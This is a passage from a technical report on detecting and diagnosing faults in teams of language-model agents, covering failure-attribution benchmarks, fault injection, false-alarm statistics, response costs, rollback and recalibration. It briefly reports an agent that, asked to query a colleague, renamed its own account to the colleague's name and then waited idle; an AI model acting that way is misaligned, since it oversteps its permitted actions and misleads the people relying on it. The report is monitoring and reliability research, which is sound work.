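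Wang and colleagues report that FAMAS, a 2025 method of this kind, identified the right step 41% of the time on the long runs of Who&When, compared with 29% for CHIEF, when both methods were given the correct answer. On the short runs, FAMAS scored 24% and CHIEF 52%. Long runs give FAMAS more data for its statistics, but it used about 432,000 tokens to diagnose each one, eight times as many as CHIEF.

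Replay with a corrected step is a form of active diagnosis and comes closest to the counterfactual definition. Chen and colleagues first have a language model propose up to three candidates, each with an agent, a step, a reason and the output a healthy agent should give. They then rerun the task and, at the candidate step, change the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake. Over the next three steps, they check whether the output matches the expected one and whether the old problem returns.

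Replaying the candidate steps raised accuracy on TraceElephant from 30.3% to 33.3% for identifying the faulty step and from 65.9% to 66.7% for identifying the faulty agent. The gain is small partly because replay can only choose among the candidates, so it doesn't help when the faulty step is not one of them. The expected output also comes from the same language model that proposed the candidate, so a replay can confirm that model's error about the task.

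Chen and colleagues stop after three steps because random variation builds up in longer reruns, and because many teams have design problems that would make them fail even after the correction. The test therefore shows whether the correction improved the next few steps, but not whether it would have made the run succeed. Testing that would require completing the reruns and repeating them, which would take much more computation.

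### Labels, position and visible errors

Human experts also sometimes disagree about which agent was at fault and at which step. Three people with experience of debugging such systems labelled TraceElephant independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then settled every disagreement by discussion, so the final benchmark gives one answer per run and does not record which answers were in doubt.

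For Magentic-One, accuracy depends on where in a run the fault occurs. Chen and colleagues' main method found 8% of the labelled steps that were in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. Most of Magentic-One's failures start early, when the orchestrator makes its plan. Accuracy did not follow this trend for CaptainAgent or SWE-Agent.

The trend could mean that the method picks the point where things visibly go wrong, which tends to come late. It could also mean that early mistakes leave little evidence for any method to find. Placing the same error early in some runs and late in others would help to separate these explanations. Other results also suggest that visible errors are easier to attribute. In CaptainAgent's runs, the method identified data-processing agents 53% of the time and web-browsing agents 22%. Failed scripts leave explicit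 error messages, while a poor search result looks much like a good one. On AgentChaosBench, faults that leave an error in the trace were also easier to attribute.

Trained methods might rely on position more directly. Zheng and colleagues trained probes to pick out the failing step from the activations of seven small language models. On short runs, the probes were right 37% to 48% of the time, while the best prompt for each model reached 11% to 24%. They conclude that the models contain information about the failure that their answers leave out. But activations also encode a step's position in the run, so a probe could gain accuracy by learning where the labelled steps usually occur. A probe trained only on position would show how much of the score comes from this.

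A random guess at the faulty step is right 19% of the time on the short runs, more often than any of the three basic prompting methods that Liao and colleagues list when those methods are not given the correct answer. A step accuracy of 20% may therefore mean very little on a run of nine steps, but it would be ten times better than chance on a run of 50.

The labels in Who&When also rest on expert judgement rather than on reruns with the labelled step corrected. A method can therefore be marked wrong for naming a step whose correction would have saved the run, or marked right for naming one whose correction would not have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, faults often entered before the step that human labellers had called decisive, which suggests that some of the labels mark a symptom of an earlier fault.

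## Testing the diagnosis system and acting on its verdicts

Fault injection gives a more reliable standard for testing a diagnosis system than the expert labels in Who&When, because the tester knows which part was broken and when. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between language-model agents, also supports injecting faults because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use.

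### Designing the test

A test needs a list of faults, several sizes of each, and a range of working conditions. The list should include broken tools, lost messages, errors in the reference and faults that every copy shares, because the operator must tell these apart from a fault in one agent.

Test faults are most informative when their size is near the limit of detection. If the threshold is 1.5 and model error can change the residual by up to 1, only faults above 2.5 are certain to raise an alarm. Testing with faults of size 1, 2 and 3 therefore reveals more than testing with a fault of size 10, which almost any method would catch. For a software agent, size might mean the length of a delay or the share of tool results that the tester corrupts.

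Tests need to cover different operating conditions because some faults show up only or mainly in certain ones, like the air-flow sensor that was wrong mainly at low flow. Agents also need repeated runs because their output varies. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* ran each of 218 tasks 15 to 25 times with randomly corrupted model weights, for a total of 6,814 runs including the clean ones.

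The tester then has to check that each fault took effect. For AgentChaosBench, the researchers compared every faulty run with the fault-free run of the same input. *When Agentic Executions Fail* explains that if the expected sign of the fault was missing, they repaired the injector and kept the case. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects faults only into tasks that the agent has already solved without one, so a failure is less likely to mean that the task was too hard.

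A fault can take effect without leaving evidence in the run's record. In one of He and colleagues' faults, an airline's booking tool reports a successful change but leaves the booking as it was. In all 29 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent saw the unchanged booking before it relied on the report, so the record contained the contradiction. The record contained no such contradiction in any of 30 runs with DeepSeek-v4-pro. No diagnosis system could detect the fault from those 30 records alone, so testers should count such cases separately from faults that left evidence but were missed.

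The fault-free controls should use the same tasks, tools and model version as the faulty runs, and there should be many of them. AgentChaosBench has 250 faulty runs but only 25 controls, which is too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

### Holding out whole conditions

A diagnosis system needs testing on data unlike its training data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using vibration recordings of machine bearings. Two pieces of one recording share the quirks of that bearing, so a model trained on one piece can label the other correctly by recognising the bearing, without having learned anything about faults.

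Vieira and colleagues review earlier studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when the test data were properly separated from the training data. Part of that drop could have come from training on fewer bearings, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. The model still performed worse on unseen bearings. Of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 in one review, only six had divided their data rigorously.

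For agents, the equivalent of a bearing is anything that affects a run in a distinctive way, such as the task, the customer or the model version. An operator could fit the system on versions 1 to 3 and test it on version 4 with the old calibration to estimate how it will perform just after an update. Testing it again after recalibrating on healthy runs of version 4 would estimate its performance in normal service. Random samples from all four versions would not provide either estimate.

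### Why injected faults flatter a system

Testers tend to inject faults that are easy to define, which often makes them easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed chip designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%), which other language models had introduced while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 bugs (1.8%) that the researchers injected into the same designs. Each injected bug changed one visible symbol, while the real bugs were in code that looked right. The reviewers rejected about a fifth of the correct designs in both cases, so injecting bugs revealed nothing new about false alarms.

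Injected faults can also differ in kind from real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tests how well AI agents find the causes of failures in data pipelines. Almost all of its ten real incidents were logic mistakes that raised no error message, and none was of the same type as any injected fault in the comparison.

Test results depend on the background signal as well as the injected fault. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, injected the same catalogue of faults into simulated signals and into recordings from an industrial test rig. The detection rate fell from 96.3% on simulated signals to 80.8% on the recordings, and false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour.

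Injection is more reliable for comparing methods. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) tested detectors on a simulated process and a real plant with the same limit on false alarms. Detection was lower on the plant, but detectors that did better than others in the simulation also tended to do better on the plant.

Natural failures reveal faults that nobody thought to inject. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those runs, the program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The benchmark's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

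A method that detects injected failures well can also miss natural ones. Dubey collected 11 natural failures from 30 runs at a high temperature setting. The monitors caught one of three invented figures and missed all seven runs that ended without an answer. A five-line check for a missing answer caught all seven. Eleven failures are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they were enough to show that the monitors have trouble detecting missing answers.

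The causes of natural failures are uncertain. *DataTrace* reduces this problem by using incidents where the system's state before and after the fix can be reproduced. A fix that works is better evidence of the cause than an expert's opinion, so an operator should store both states whenever a fix works.

### What to measure

Test results should report the false alarm rate and the share of missed faults together, for each fault type and size. On recordings of a water-circulation rig, Klymenko's method detected 32 of 33 disturbances but also raised 46 false alarms an hour.

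Test results should also report missed faults alongside delay. A system that finds only large faults may have a short median delay because the median excludes the small faults it misses. The measured delay should also include the time the system takes to identify a suspect. Klymenko's method has a median detection delay of 3 seconds on simulated signals, but then waits another 40 seconds before it gives a cause.

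Isolation accuracy has a similar problem, because testers usually calculate it only for detected faults. Suppose one system detects 50 of 100 faults and names the right agent for 45, while another detects 90 and names the right agent for 72. The first system has the higher isolation accuracy, 90% compared with 80%, but the second names the right agent for 27 more faults.

For a system that returns candidate sets, the tester should report both how often the set contains the faulty agent and how large the set is on average. Both figures are needed because a system could always include the faulty agent by listing the whole fleet, or keep the set as small as possible by listing only one agent.

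Faults that are not on the diagnosis system's list need a separate test. Pill and colleagues describe a rocket-engine benchmark in which the organisers add faults that the competitors have never seen, and the right answer is "unknown" if the symptoms differ from those of known faults. An operator can run the same kind of test by removing one fault type at a time from the system's list and then injecting that fault.

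A single combined score can hide an unusable system. The DX Competition of 2025 used

score = ((1 − false alarm rate) + detection rate + isolation accuracy)/3.

Two very different systems can get the same result:

| System | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Isolation accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm always on | 100% | 100% | 90% | 63% |
| No false alarms | 0% | 50% | 40% | 63% |

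The first system's alarm carries no information, so an operator would have to ignore it. The second system misses half the faults, but every alarm it raises is real. The winner of the LiU-ICE competition scored 71.2% even though its alarm was on for 91.3% of fault-free driving. It seems better to set a maximum false alarm rate first, then compare detection and isolation only among the systems that meet it.

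### How many fault-free runs are enough

A test with no false alarms does not prove that the false alarm rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is q per run. The probability of no false alarms in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Dubey's checks raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate of q = 1 − 0.05^(1/63) = 4.6% per run. A separate check on the form of tool results raised none in 1,825.

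| Fault-free runs without a false alarm | Upper limit on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 63 | 4.6% |
| 1,825 | 0.16% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

A quick approximation is 3/n, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. For 63 runs, it gives 4.8%.

The true rate may be much lower than this limit. But if 5,000 agents each complete one run an hour, a rate of 4.6% would mean about 230 false alarms an hour, and 0.16% would mean 8. The same calculation applies to missed faults. A system that finds all 25 examples of a fault type could still miss up to 11% of such faults.

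*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-written text and warns that it can be invalid when cases are related. If the 63 runs were nine repeats of each of seven tasks, and the task alone determined whether an alarm went off, there would be only seven independent cases and the limit would be 35%.

The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 5% has a 4% chance of getting through 63 runs without a false alarm. A tester who tries up to 20 batches of 63 runs has a 55% chance of seeing at least one batch without a false alarm, and reporting only that batch would make the detector look better than it is.

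### Matching the response to the candidate set

A diagnosis needs to separate only those faults that require different responses. If the fault could be in either the prompt or the weights, and the same update changed both, rolling back the update fixes it in either case. But if the fault could be in either agent 3 or the reference, the diagnosis needs to separate them, because withdrawing agent 3 may remove a healthy agent and leave the fault in place.

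| Response | When it suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more evidence | Waiting does little damage, and the candidates should soon behave differently | The fault continues in the meantime |
| Run a test task | A chosen input would separate the candidates | The task may not reproduce the conditions that cause the fault |
| Withdraw one agent | The candidates are one or a few independent agents | A replacement copy has the same shared faults |
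| Roll back the version for the whole fleet | Many agents changed after an update | It loses the update's improvements and doesn't repair tools |
| Stop the work | Possible damage is severe, and no narrower response covers all the candidates | Healthy agents stop too, and stopping can be unsafe |

Withdrawing one agent may not fix a team of interacting agents. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of agent operations that failures of planning and coordination often have no single faulty agent. Replacing an agent would not supply a missing subtask or resolve two conflicting instructions.

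When some candidates are more likely to be faulty than others, the operator can compare expected costs. Suppose exactly one of two agents is faulty, and there is an 80% chance that it is agent A and a 20% chance that it is agent B. Withdrawing an agent costs $200, whether or not it is faulty. Leaving the faulty agent at work costs $2,000. A test task costs $50 and correctly identifies the faulty agent 95% of the time.

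| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Withdraw A | 200 + 0.2·2,000 = $600 |
| Withdraw B | 200 + 0.8·2,000 = $1,800 |
| Withdraw both | 2·200 = $400 |
| Test, then withdraw the agent it points to | 50 + 200 + 0.05·2,000 = $350 |
| Test, then withdraw A if it points to A, or both if it points to B | 50 + 0.77·200 + 0.01·2,000 + 0.23·400 = $316 |

Withdrawing only the likelier agent costs more than withdrawing both. Withdrawing an agent is worthwhile if its probability of being faulty exceeds 200/2,000 = 10%, and B's does. If the test points to A, B's probability falls to about 1% and B can stay in service. If it points to B, A's probability is still 17%, so both should be withdrawn.

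The answer changes if testing takes time. If the faulty agent does another $100 of damage during the test, the last option costs $416, and withdrawing both agents immediately is cheaper. The probabilities also have to be realistic. If the fault might be in something that A and B share, the comparison needs to include that as a third candidate, and withdrawing both agents may not fix the fault.

The operator can test a response to a fault before using it. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents to propose corrections for faults in a chemical process. Their system tries each correction in a simulation and checks it against the plant's safety rules and operating limits. If it finds no acceptable plan in time, it hands control to a conventional safety system. They tested the system only on simulated plants, and few operators of software agents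 have a comparable simulator.

### Rolling a run back and trying again

Another response is to return a failed run to an earlier step and let the agent continue from there. Dubey tested this on a set of 120 runs, of which the deterministic checks had flagged 55, all of them wrong. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then tried several instructions, three times each, and a control in which the agent simply ran again.

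| What the agent received | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| No new instruction (plain resampling) | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to re-check its work | 36% |
| The finding, with values | 36% |
| The name of the failing check, without values | 45% |

Naming the failing check recovered 25 runs and raised task success from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. Of the five instructions tested, it was the only one that clearly beat plain resampling after correction for multiple comparisons. Giving the agent more detail did not help, although 26 of the 55 messages that included values contained the correct total.

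The experiment does not show that finding the exact error was necessary. A general instruction to re-check recovered 36%, and Dubey compared each instruction with plain resampling, not with the other instructions. The experiment also did not test whether a system can identify the faulty member of a team. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so retries could not turn a correct run into a failure. A monitor with a 17% false alarm rate would trigger retries of many correct runs, and some might then fail.

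A retry also does little for a lasting fault. In 25 further runs with five kinds of injected fault, retrying fixed only abrupt changes of goal, and did so in four of five cases. A broken tool returned the same broken result when retried. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* judges that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would repeat it. These judgements are based on the records, and nobody checked them by rerunning the teams.

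Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo what it has done elsewhere. The same paper describes an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague for information. Instead, it renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to a third person and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting. After a rollback, the account would still have the wrong name.

An agent that retries a task could repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a key and rejecting duplicates, but a language model may word the repeated request differently and get a new key. The operator therefore needs to keep a record of completed actions outside the agent's memory and check it before any retry.

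### When to recalibrate

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on validating agents and found that only 14 dealt mainly with validity over time. It recommends renewing the evidence of validity after deployment, because memory, updates and new ways of working can change an agent.

The operator should check the calibration after a change of model, prompt, tool or type of task, or when the number of alarms changes without explanation. One way is to run stored tasks whose correct results are known and count the alarms in the runs that succeed. If the threshold is meant to give a 1% false alarm rate, 200 successful runs should produce two false alarms on average. Six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time and would justify recalibrating.

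The operator can't tell from the same runs whether the alarm has become less sensitive, because even a correct threshold has a 13% chance of giving no false alarms in 200 runs. To check this, the operator has to inject some of the original faults again. Repeating those tests after every recalibration also guards against a threshold that prevents false alarms but misses real faults.

Automatic recalibration is risky when a fault grows slowly. Suppose the reference moves a tenth of the way towards the agent's latest reading each day, and a fault adds 0.05 to the reading each day. Ignoring noise, the residual r changes from one day to the next according to

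r(t+1) = 0.9·r(t) + 0.05,

and settles at 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. With a threshold of 1.5, the alarm never goes off, although the fault reaches 18 after a year. A fixed reference would raise the alarm after about a month. In general, an adaptive reference of this kind absorbs any fault that grows by less per day than the threshold times the daily adjustment, which here is 0.15.

One safeguard is to keep the last reference that someone verified and compare both the agent and the adaptive reference with it. The operator should also pause automatic updates while an alarm is open and calibrate only on runs with verified results. If the adaptive reference has moved too far from the verified one, a person should find out why before accepting the change.

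The fixed reference shows that something changed but not why. Klymenko proves that a slow sensor drift and an equal real trend can produce identical readings, so no test on that sensor alone can tell them apart. In simulations, the method attributed only 2 of 207 detected drifts to the sensor. With a second sensor that measured how fast the quantity was changing, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly. For an agent that makes more tool calls every month, a frozen copy running today's tasks can serve as the second sensor.
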